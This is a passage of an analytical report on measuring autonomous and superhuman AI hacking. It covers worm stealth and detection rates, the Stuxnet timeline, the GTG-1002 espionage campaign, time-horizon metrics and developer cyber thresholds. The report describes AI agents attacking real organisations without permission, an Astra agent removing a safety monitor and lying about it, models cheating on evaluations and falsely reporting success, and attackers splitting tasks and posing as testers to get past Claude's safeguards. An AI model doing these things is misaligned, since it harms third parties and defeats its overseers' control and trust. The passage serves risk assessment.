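| New, busy worm | B (traffic) | 17 of 20 | 2 days | 15% |

The new worm evades detector A much more often than the old one does, while the old worm evades detector B much more often. Both rankings are correct, and combining the detectors doesn't produce a neutral one. If the detectors work independently, the old worm escapes both in 7% of runs (10% of 70%) and the new one in 12%, but 20 runs are too few to establish such a small difference.

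The UK's AISI tested AI agents on a copy of its own cloud research platform, with the same defences as the real one. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of the same activity, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

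A detection rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a detector that raises alarms all the time would flag even well-hidden malware. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared automated defenders with human operators over 134 simulated attacks. Vejde, an automated defender, limited the cost of the attacks best but had the highest defence costs. The human operators were best at avoiding false alerts.

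### Stuxnet as the human benchmark

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of a self-spreading program that stayed hidden for years. Most of the dates below come from *Stuxnet 0.5* by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, the security company Symantec's analysis of the oldest known version.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2005 | Registration of a server that version 0.5 would later contact |
| 15 November 2007 | Someone submits a copy of version 0.5 to a public malware-scanning service |
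| 22 June 2009 | Compilation date of version 1.001 |
| 4 July 2009 | Version 0.5 stops spreading, as programmed |
| March and April 2010 | Compilation dates of two further versions |
| 2010 | Researchers discover Stuxnet |
| 2013 | Symantec publishes its analysis of version 0.5 |

The benchmark depends on which of these dates one uses. The server registration shows that someone was preparing an operation in 2005, but not that any computer was infected. The safest starting point is November 2007, when a copy certainly existed and McDonald and colleagues judged that it was already in circulation. Counting from then, Stuxnet went unrecognised for more than two years, and version 0.5 for more than five. The longer figure somewhat overstates how well version 0.5 evaded detection, because it had stopped spreading for more than three of those years.

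The 2007 submission also shows how ambiguous "undetected" can be. A malware-detection service had a copy of Stuxnet, but the public didn't learn what it was until much later. The discovery of version 0.5 moved the first known use of Stuxnet back by two years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet computer virus much older than once thought*. McDonald and colleagues say that further versions exist which nobody has recovered, so the known history may change again. Symantec was still finding a small number of dormant copies around the world in the year before it published.

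Stuxnet stayed undetected with little help from its makers. They expected it to reach networks with no internet connection, so they designed version 0.5 to work by itself. They could send it new code but could not direct it in detail. This makes it a fairer comparison for an autonomous AI system than a spying operation in which people choose every step. However, Stuxnet evaded the defences of 2007 to 2010, and the same program would probably be detected sooner today.

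Stealth like Stuxnet's would be hard to demonstrate in a test, and a perfect score in a week-long test would be very weak evidence of it. To have an even chance of lasting two years undetected, a program needs a daily chance of detection below one in a thousand. Suppose an AI system went through 15 seven-day runs, as the Toronto worm did, but with a good detector in place, and was never detected. Those 105 days would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a daily chance of detection of almost 3%. At that rate, defenders would find half of all copies within about 24 days.

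### Speed against stealth

Slammer, at the opposite extreme, did nothing to hide itself, and it spread so fast that detection made little difference to how far it got.

Spreading faster usually makes a worm easier to find, partly because every infected machine gives defenders another chance to notice it. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance per day that someone notices the worm on any one machine, and one discovery exposes the whole worm. A worm on a single machine then has a 69% chance of staying undetected for a year. On 1,000 machines, it has a 37% chance of staying undetected for a day and less than a 0.1% chance of staying undetected for a week. The calculation assumes that discoveries on different machines are independent, which isn't quite true when they all run the same security product, but the difference is large enough that some error wouldn't change the conclusion.

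Defenders can also use a virus's speed to detect it. Cohen suggested setting a threshold for events that are rare in normal use and reporting any program that exceeds it. An attacker who learns the threshold can keep a virus below it, but the virus then has to spread more slowly.

If a threshold held each copy of a worm like Slammer to scanning one address per minute, instead of about 4,000 per second, the worm would be 240,000 times slower, and its doubling time would rise from 8.5 seconds to almost 24 days. Infecting half of its 75,000 targets would take about a year instead of a little over two minutes, which would leave plenty of time to patch them.

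Stuxnet's history fits this pattern. Version 0.5 could spread only through project files for the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial equipment, while each later version had at least five ways to spread. McDonald and colleagues describe the later versions as more aggressive, and researchers discovered Stuxnet within about a year and a half after version 1.001 was compiled. Version 0.5 stayed unrecognised for much longer. This is weak evidence at best, because Stuxnet is only one family of malware and its versions differed in other ways.

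The trade-off between speed and stealth also depends on the detector. Trying more addresses per second doesn't make a worm easier to catch if the detector only examines files. But few defenders rely on such a detector alone, so one program is unlikely to hold the record for both.

### What is known about AI systems

We can learn almost nothing from the Toronto worm about how well AI can evade detection, and its conspicuous behaviour is not evidence that AI systems are bad at hiding. Guan and colleagues deliberately did not design or instruct it to cover its tracks or reduce its network traffic, and gave it no tools for doing so. They made this sensible choice because they thought better concealment would make the worm more dangerous without being necessary to prove their point.

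Such a worm also generates more traffic for defenders to notice, because it has to copy and query a language model. There appears to be no published measurement of how much this helps them.

Official tests have also mostly left defenders out. Ghanem (2025) wrote in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that one weakness of standard hacking tests is that they represent defensive monitoring poorly. When AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said its future ranges would include active monitoring, software that protects individual machines, and real-time responses to attacks. Help Net Security reports that Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, still had no human or AI responders.

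The OpenAI models succeeded on that range, so its automated protection did not stop them. They may still have been detected, because an alert would have had no effect if nobody was there to act on it.

An attacker doesn't necessarily have to stay hidden. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" detection and any security team. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

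The length of the runs suggests roughly how much time defenders would have to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra never finished in under five hours, so defenders who noticed it and cut it off within that time would have stopped every run. Its median run took 15.4 hours, so defenders who checked their alerts only once a day would often have been too late. A faster model could therefore be harder to stop even if it were no better at hiding.

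Monitoring has caught at least one AI agent outside a simulation. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through an anonymity network. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and traced the problem to a single run. This shows a well-monitored organisation can notice such behaviour quickly, but it doesn't establish a detection rate, because the number of missed cases is unknown.

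No official institute appears to have published a detection rate for AI attackers facing live defenders. Two research projects have built tests that could produce one, using AI for both attack and defense. *Synthetic APTs* runs five attacker profiles, all using the same AI model, in two simulated networks and records how long the AI defender takes to notice each one. The defender starts 30 minutes before the attacker, a head start that real security teams seldom get. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) runs the same AI attacker with and without AI defenders on the same machines, so any difference in results comes from the defenders. But it measures how often the attack succeeds, which a defender can reduce by securing a machine in advance without ever noticing the attacker.

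## What would count as autonomous and superhuman

Autonomy is separate from skill. An AI system could be very good at breaking into computers, spreading and hiding, and still rely on a person for its most important decisions. A talented hacker who needs a manager's permission for every step is also skilled without being autonomous. The Slammer worm ran without anyone's help but could decide almost nothing.

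Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels* makes a related distinction between narrow technical skills and broader "agentic" skills. Finding a vulnerability or writing an exploit is a narrow skill, with a clear goal and test of success. Choosing whom to attack with ransomware takes agentic skills, because the task is open-ended and the information is messy. A model can write excellent exploits and still be unable to adapt when a plan fails.

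### What people do after launch

A practical way to judge autonomy is to look at what people still have to do once an attack has begun. They may choose the targets, approve certain steps or repair failures. People's work before launch shouldn't count against a system's autonomy, because every worm had an author who set its goal and methods. That work does affect how much of the skill can be credited to the AI.

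A classic worm needs no one to do any of these jobs, but only because its author fixed the plan in advance. The faulty first version of Code Red kept running uselessly until its author replaced it. An AI agent can notice that a step has failed and try something else. It may also get stuck or falsely report success, and then a person has to step in.

Needing human approval is a bigger handicap for a worm than for an attack on a single organisation. WannaCry infected an average of about nine systems per second. A worm that needed even one human approval per machine couldn't spread nearly that fast.

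An AI system may also choose targets that nobody gave it. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission, and AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. This is autonomy in the ordinary sense, but it isn't evidence that the system could carry out an operator's plan. NotPetya also hit companies its makers probably hadn't targeted, but it spread through network connections and didn't choose its targets.

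### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known example of partial autonomy is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

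The attackers built a program that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. Each task looked innocent by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security companies doing defensive tests. Claude explored networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploit code, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It mostly used standard open-source tools.

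People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. In a shorter summary, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

Two worked examples in the full report suggest an even smaller human share. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while people spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and people spent 5 to 20 minutes. If Claude's shorter times match people's shorter times, and longer match longer, people accounted for about 3–5% of the total time. The 10–20% figure is presumably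 higher because it includes setting up each campaign.

Whether a campaign needed human approval is a better measure of its autonomy than the share of the work humans did. Someone who spends two minutes approving an attack has done almost none of the work, but the attack would have stopped without their approval. If the attackers could have removed the approval step and got the same results, the system was capable of running alone, and they kept the step because they preferred to stay in control, as a spy agency might.

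In Anthropic's account, people approved which data to steal, which looks like ordinary caution. They also had to check Claude's results, because it claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Slammer didn't have this problem because it didn't report results to anyone.

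### How far to trust the account

Many security researchers were unimpressed, and The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collects their complaints. Anthropic didn't name the tools or publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as file fingerprints and internet addresses that let defenders check whether the same attacker has been in their own systems. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the affair a marketing stunt.

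The missing indicators make it harder to confirm that the attacks happened as Anthropic described. Even with them, outsiders couldn't tell how autonomous the attacks were, because a file fingerprint doesn't show whether a person or Claude decided to use the file. Outsiders would need the records of what the attackers asked Claude to do, which only Anthropic can provide. Anthropic inferred the human share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It couldn't see any planning or checking that people did outside Claude, so the true human share may be larger.

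Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, raises a different objection in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He asks why the models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users can't get that. He seems to misread the figure, which is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work the AI did, not how often it succeeded. The attackers got into only a handful of about 30 targets, and they also ran into the invented results that other users complain about.

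*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports a broader doubt that AI agents could already carry out multi-step tasks without human input. As a general claim, this is out of date, since several models have completed AISI's 32-step network attack without help. But those models came out in 2026, so their success doesn't show what an older model did in September 2025. Claude probably did long stretches of the work by itself and needed people in between, which is roughly what Anthropic says, though the exact percentages deserve little weight.

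The table compares the campaign with other systems.

| System | Who chose the targets? | Who approved steps? | Who dealt with failures? | Could it change its plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | The program, at random | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| Code Red | The program, at random | Nobody | Its author, with a new version | No |
| GTG-1002 campaign | People | People, perhaps 4–6 times per campaign | Claude, with people checking its results | Yes |
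| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | AISI, before launch | Nobody | The model | Yes |
| Toronto worm | The worm, within the test network | Nobody | The worm, some of the time | Yes |

By this standard, the Toronto worm is the most autonomous of the five, although it is far from the most skilled. It picked its own targets, ran for a week without help and could change its approach.

### Whom the AI has to beat

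Calling an AI's hacking "superhuman" requires a human baseline, which could be the best program that people have written, a single professional, a top team or a state. A program can't respond to anything its author didn't foresee, a professional can but has to sleep, and a state can hire a thousand professionals and wait for years.

AISI found that in 2023 models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks, which require less than a year of experience, and that in 2025 they began completing tasks that typically require more than ten years. This does not show that they are better than the people who normally do those tasks. Hackers also specialise, so an expert in one kind of software may be a beginner with another.

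The most widely used scale for teams and states comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation, and has five levels of "operational capacity". RAND wanted to describe how well AI developers must protect their models, so it matched each level of attacker to a level of security that would probably stop them. It later reused the scale in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. The figures below follow Dean's summary in *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

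| Level | Typical attacker | Budget | Time | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | Up to $1,000 | Several days | Not given |
| OC2 | Individual professional | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Not given |
| OC3 | Major criminal group or insider | Up to $1 million | Several months | About 10 |
| OC4 | State-sponsored group or intelligence agency | Up to $10 million | About a year | About 100 |
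| OC5 | Leading state, on a top priority | Up to $1 billion | Several years | About 1,000 |

Famous malware spans the whole scale. ILOVEYOU took about two person-weeks, close to a hobbyist's effort. EternalBlue may have cost about as much as an OC3 operation, even though one of the world's best-funded agencies made it. The full Stuxnet operation cost $1 billion to $2 billion, at or beyond the top of OC5. "Better than state malware" could therefore mean almost anything from OC3 upwards.

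The levels describe what an attacker can spend, so they can understate an AI's ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took less than a day, well within OC1, but very few hobbyists could have taken over that network. An AI system's level should be based on which human operations it can match rather than how much it spends.

### Time horizons

Another approach is to measure the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take people. Dean defines the "hacking horizon" as the time T for which an AI can do half of the hacking tasks that take a top five-person team time T. The AI must use no more time or money than the team would.

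A companion measure, "top-hacker-equivalents", gives the size of a team. It is the largest number of top professionals whose work over a given period the AI could replace, doing 95% of the tasks at no greater cost or time. Dean converts one measure into the other by counting hours of work. If the hacking horizon is H hours and the period has W working hours, the number of hackers is:

N = 5H / W

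A horizon of 400 hours represents 2,000 hours of human work, equivalent to 250 hackers working an eight-hour day or 10 hackers working 200 hours each. Dean forecast that the leading American company would go from a horizon of 10 minutes in December 2024 to 5 hours in December 2026 and 400 hours in August 2027.

The conversion treats 250 people working for a day as equal to five people working for ten weeks, although some steps can't begin until others have finished. Dean acknowledges this and assumes that the advantages of larger and smaller teams cancel out, but he doesn't mention adjusting for the different success rates. An AI that completes half of the tasks of a given length will usually complete fewer than 95% of them, so the formula probably overstates how many hackers it could replace.

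The forecast also starts from contest problems. Dean used Cybench, a test of 40 problems from professional-level hacking competitions, which the fastest human teams solved in between 2 minutes and 25 hours. Real attacks are less well defined and may have no solution, so Dean assumed that a perfect score on the 25-hour problems would correspond to a hacking horizon of only 5 hours. It is sensible to adjust downward, but the factor of five is a guess.

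AISI measures something similar for a single expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines a model's time horizon as how long an expert would need for tasks that the model completes with an 80% success rate. The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. It limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results from different years would be comparable. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

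In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which means growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing about 5.9 times a year. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Only six of AISI's tasks took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, so the tasks were too short to show where either model would start to fail.

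AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend for models from the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger limit. A steepening of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, though AISI fitted the two trends to different periods. The 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation, because it is longer than the longest task AISI had described earlier. It is also unclear how a two-hour horizon fits with Mythos Preview's perfect record on tasks of eight hours or more.

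A study by the research firm Lyptus Research, with ten professional security experts, found somewhat slower growth. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the doubling time since 2024 was 5.7 months, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours. The studies found that the horizon doubles in months, and the evidence probably doesn't support a more precise estimate. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason for caution.

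Even a perfectly measured horizon wouldn't show that a system was superhuman, because it only covers tasks that people can also finish. A model with a 100-hour horizon might still be slower, clumsier or more expensive than a human expert. Dean's measure comes closer because it requires the AI to match people's time and cost. Neither measure includes tasks that no human team could do, and completing those would be the clearest evidence of superhuman skill.

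The horizon also depends on the kind of task. AISI found that one open-weight model matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on long attacks against simulated networks. A score on short exercises can therefore make a model look several months more advanced than it is at running a whole attack.

### Three rules for declaring a winner

After scoring an AI system and a human opponent on breaking in, speed, reach and stealth, testers could use any of three rules to decide whether the AI is superhuman, and these rules often give different answers. They could require the AI to do better on every measure. They could combine the measures into a weighted score, so that strength on one makes up for weakness on another. Or they could require only equal results at a lower cost.

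| Case | Better on every measure | Weighted score | Equal results at lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worm slower than Slammer that can use thirty flaws | Fails on speed | Depends on the weights | Unclear, because the results differ |
| A copy of a published exploit | Fails, because it only ties | Ties | Passes, unless people may copy too |
| A system that beats every worm but loses to ten professionals | Depends on the opponent | Depends on the opponent | Depends on how much the AI may spend |
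| A bug-finder that outpaces people | Fails | Passes only if bug-finding counts for most of the score | Passes on that task |

The slow AI worm that can use thirty flaws resembles the Toronto worm, which spread about 16,000 times more slowly than Slammer. Whether the AI worm beats Slammer on a weighted score depends on how testers average the measures, which can seem like a minor detail. Suppose they measure only speed and the number of flaws a worm can use, each as a ratio to Slammer's result. Slammer scores 1 on both, and the AI worm scores 1/16,000 on speed and 30 on flaws. If testers take a weighted average of these ratios, the AI worm wins unless speed has more than about 97% of the weight. If they take a weighted average of the logarithms instead, which treats ten times faster and ten times slower as equal and opposite, the AI worm loses once speed has more than about 26% of the weight.

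These two calculations compare the same worms, so a weighted score shouldn't decide the question by itself. It is more informative to say that the AI worm is much slower and much more versatile. Even the versatility may not be superhuman. Known human-written worms used about seven exploits at most, but a good team could probably put thirty published exploits into one program if it had a reason to. The AI worm's result would be far more impressive if it found the thirty flaws itself.

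One weakness of the cost rule is that an AI system could satisfy it by copying a published exploit. EternalBlue may have cost the NSA up to $1.3 million in today's money, but an AI system could copy the leaked version for almost nothing. The copy would be just as powerful, yet it would show almost no skill. The rule makes sense only if people and the AI system start with the same materials, in which case people can copy the exploit cheaply too. If the AI system then built a working worm around the exploit in an hour and people needed a month, it would have beaten them at development speed, but not at exploit writing. An exploit that the model reproduces from its training data should also count as a copy.

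An AI system could beat every known worm but lose to a fairly ordinary OC3 team of ten professionals, because professionals can adapt and worms can't. Comparing one system with ten people is fair because the system can run as many copies as its budget allows. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, ten professionals cost $40,000 for a 40-hour week, which would pay for almost 240 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. If the AI still lost with that budget, calling it a superhuman hacker would be misleading.

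A bug-finder, by contrast, can be superhuman at one task without being able to break into anything. Fuzzers, which feed huge numbers of malformed inputs to a program and record the ones that crash it, have long been able to try more inputs than any person could. Language models have since made bug-finding much more capable, but Halstead and Righetti observed that, in the models available up to January 2026, progress at finding flaws was ahead of the ability to exploit them. Such results are useful, but a claim that a bug-finder is superhuman has to name the task.

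The cost rule seems best for comparing systems on a single ability, provided that both sides start with the same materials and failed attempts count toward each side's cost. The strict rule suits the much larger claim that an AI is a better hacker than people overall. To test that claim, the AI should be compared with a top human team rather than a program, which can't do everything a hacker does.

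### Does beating all known malware show superhuman hacking?

It is tempting to skip the human opponents and argue from the malware alone. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Known malware includes the best that people have written.
2. How well that malware performed shows how skilled its authors were.
3. The AI system beat it under fair conditions.
4. The AI system did the work itself.
5. Anything that beats the best human-written malware is better at hacking than people are.
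6. Therefore, the AI system is a superhuman hacker.

Known malware almost certainly doesn't include all of the best work, especially by OC5 teams, whose expertise Dean describes as years ahead of anything public. This gap matters less for comparing speed and reach, because a worm that infects millions of machines is very hard to hide. That reasoning doesn't apply to stealth, and it applies only a little to breaking in.

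A program's performance is also an unreliable guide to its authors' skill. NotPetya's makers tried to keep it inside Ukraine, and Stuxnet's wanted to damage one facility, so neither program shows how far its authors could have made a worm spread. Judging each program by its authors' goals, such as precision and stealth for Stuxnet, removes much of this difficulty, but it also means that no single program can represent human skill in general.

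A fair test is hard to arrange because defences have changed since the old worms came out. Testers could let people update the worms for modern machines, but the AI would then be competing with those people as well as with the original authors. The AI may also have learned from published analyses of the programs it has to beat. That is legitimate in itself, since human authors learn from earlier malware too, but it means the natural opponent is someone working today with the same knowledge rather than the author of a worm from 2003.

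An AI's attack is not autonomous if people chose its targets, approved its actions or corrected its mistakes, as they did in the GTG-1002 campaign. Help given before launch is harder to judge. The Toronto worm depended on tools that researchers had written, but every human-written worm also depends on tools and code that other people wrote. It seems reasonable to allow general-purpose tools on both sides but give no credit for anything that solves part of the test, such as a ready-made exploit for one of the targets.

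The step from malware to hacking in general is the weakest. A worm is only one product of human hacking, and its design is fixed before it reaches its targets, whereas a human team can study a network, change its plan, or trick an employee into handing over a password. An AI that beats every worm might therefore still not beat the people who write them, as the case of the ten professionals shows.

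An AI system could spread better than any malware people have released and still be a worse hacker than many professionals. There is some reason to compare an autonomous program with worms instead of live teams, since no team could break into nine computers per second by hand, and people write worms because they can't. Outperforming every earlier worm would be significant, and it would justify calling the system superhuman malware.

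## Thresholds that developers, researchers and laws already use

AI developers and lawmakers have set thresholds for dangerous cyber capability, but none of the main ones refers to a past virus or worm. Some depend on what a model can do by itself, and others on how much it would help an attacker or how much damage could follow. A model can therefore cross one threshold and stay well below another.

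### The developers' levels

OpenAI rates its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which has two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could create new ones.

In December 2025, OpenAI described two ways for a model to reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. The model can develop working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely, or it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A test can show whether a model writes such exploits, but it is harder to establish whether the model meaningfully assists, because that requires comparing attackers who have the model with attackers who don't.

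*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High level vague. It also objects that the formal definition requires the model to automate attacks, even though AI might make human attackers far more dangerous before it automates anything. The wording about assistance partly answers this objection.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level, and a model needs to meet only one:

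- Without human intervention, it can find flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working zero-day exploits for them.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

Neither condition compares the model with people. The second refers to past attacks only by requiring a new strategy, so a model that could just repeat NotPetya would not meet it. A test could show whether a model meets each condition if everyone agreed on what "many" and "hardened" meant.

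Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*), but the company was still using both levels in November.

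Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Because the definition includes harm, deciding whether a model has reached this level requires a forecast of what attackers would do, as well as a test of the model. The previous version set the level at a tenfold or greater reduction in the cost of an attack, which would have been easier to measure.

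Meta's 2025 framework starts with catastrophic outcomes, then identifies the abilities that could cause them. One of its cyber outcomes is the automated takeover of a company network protected to the best current standards. Another is the automated discovery and exploitation of serious zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them. AISI's Zero Energy range comes fairly close to testing the network takeover, although its machines lacked the latest patches.

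Meta's highest level applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" such an attack. Testing the model alone can't establish that, because it also depends on what else is available. If a competitor released an equally capable model first, Meta's model might not meet the threshold.

Anthropic has no comparable level. Halstead and Righetti note that its 2026 safety policy does not include cyber risk, unlike those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic still tested Mythos Preview's cyber abilities at length and at first gave access only to selected organisations. But without a threshold, outsiders have no published standard for judging such decisions.

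| Developer's threshold | What it depends on | Could a test settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model's abilities, or help given to attackers | Yes for exploits, with difficulty for help |
| OpenAI, Critical | What the model can do without people | Yes, with agreed definitions |
| Google DeepMind, cyber level | Help given to attackers and the resulting harm | Only together with a forecast |
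| Meta, highest level | Whether the model uniquely enables a catastrophic outcome | Only in part |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its 2026 policy | Not applicable |

### How Astra reached the Critical level

OpenAI's models moved through these levels quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as though each new model could be High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

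On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. By 18 August it had preliminary evidence that Astra met the threshold, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It designated Astra Critical on 1 September.

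Part of the evidence came from tests that used publicly known software flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model had already seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8 that had become public more recently. V8 is the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. In this test, Astra gained the ability to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days, which are flaws not previously known to the developer, and used them in an exploit.

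The rest came from expert-led assessments. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system that together let an ordinary user gain the highest level of permissions.

These results are impressive, but they don't quite show that the first condition was met. OpenAI described results for one browser and one operating system, not "many" critical systems. It also summarised the condition in its announcement as working "without a person guiding each step", which is weaker than working without human intervention. It is unclear how much the experts contributed. OpenAI may have withheld further evidence because publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers.

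Neither exploit would count as elite under Halstead and Righetti's definition. The browser attack needs a user to open a file, and the operating-system attack needs an account on the machine. So a model can reach the top of OpenAI's scale without public evidence that it can match EternalBlue.

The best outside support for the rating came three months later and concerns the second condition. Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network in every run it completed and had to work out its own route. The network had no live defenders, but the result is much closer to a complete attack on a hardened target than anything OpenAI published in September.

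Few people seem to have argued publicly over whether Astra deserved the rating. OpenAI had some reason not to exaggerate, because the rating delayed its product, but calling a model dangerously capable can also be good advertising. The decision is largely internal. A group of OpenAI leaders oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards a model needs.

The release of a Critical model is easier to question. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber features. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders later through the Daybreak Blue programme. Everyone else would get a version that refuses dangerous requests, with automated monitoring of what the model does.

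In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around these restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one in twelve. Attempts are not independent, but if they were, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI has other layers of protection, but the refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker.

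OpenAI also had to guard against the model attacking someone without being told to. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week later. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August.

It then built a similar test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. However, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that in October the company disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. Astra's perfect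 score evidently didn't rule out misbehaviour outside the test.

In November, OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the Critical rating. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that researchers used it to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. The model also helped develop exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, of which 588 were previously unknown. These counts are much larger than those OpenAI gave for Astra, but they cover only two pieces of software, and it is unclear from "helped" how much of the work people did. OpenAI released the model only to vetted customers.

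### A threshold based on lone hackers

Halstead and Righetti propose a threshold called "Elite Exploit Uplift", which is based on what people can do with AI. A model would reach it if a study found that access to the model enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to find vulnerabilities and write elite exploits in three months of full-time work. These hackers are individual professionals, the second of RAND's five levels.

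It would be a large change. By Halstead and Righetti's estimate, a quarter of these professionals is 2,500 to 25,000 people, but only about five elite exploits are known from all of 2025.

This threshold doesn't require autonomy, because a model could reach it by helping hackers at every step, even if it could never finish an exploit alone. A model that reliably wrote elite exploits by itself would almost certainly reach it too, since the hackers would only have to ask for one. We should therefore expect models to cross this threshold before they can match EternalBlue without human help, or at the same time.

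The result would be more direct evidence of who could carry out an attack than a score on a hacking benchmark. But the study would be expensive and rather dangerous, because success would mean that many participants leave with a working exploit worth perhaps $10 million.

They did not think any model had reached the threshold when they published their report, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. They thought it hard to rule out that such a version would reach it. Their judgment therefore depended partly on access to the model. A model kept behind a company's safeguards could cross the threshold without becoming more skilled, once anyone can download it.

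### From capability to expected damage

To estimate how much harm would follow, Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to leading states, and give each class two probabilities. Capability is the probability that a randomly chosen member could launch a data-damaging worm within a year. Willingness is the probability that at least one member would launch one if able to. Their product, p, is the chance that the class attacks that year.

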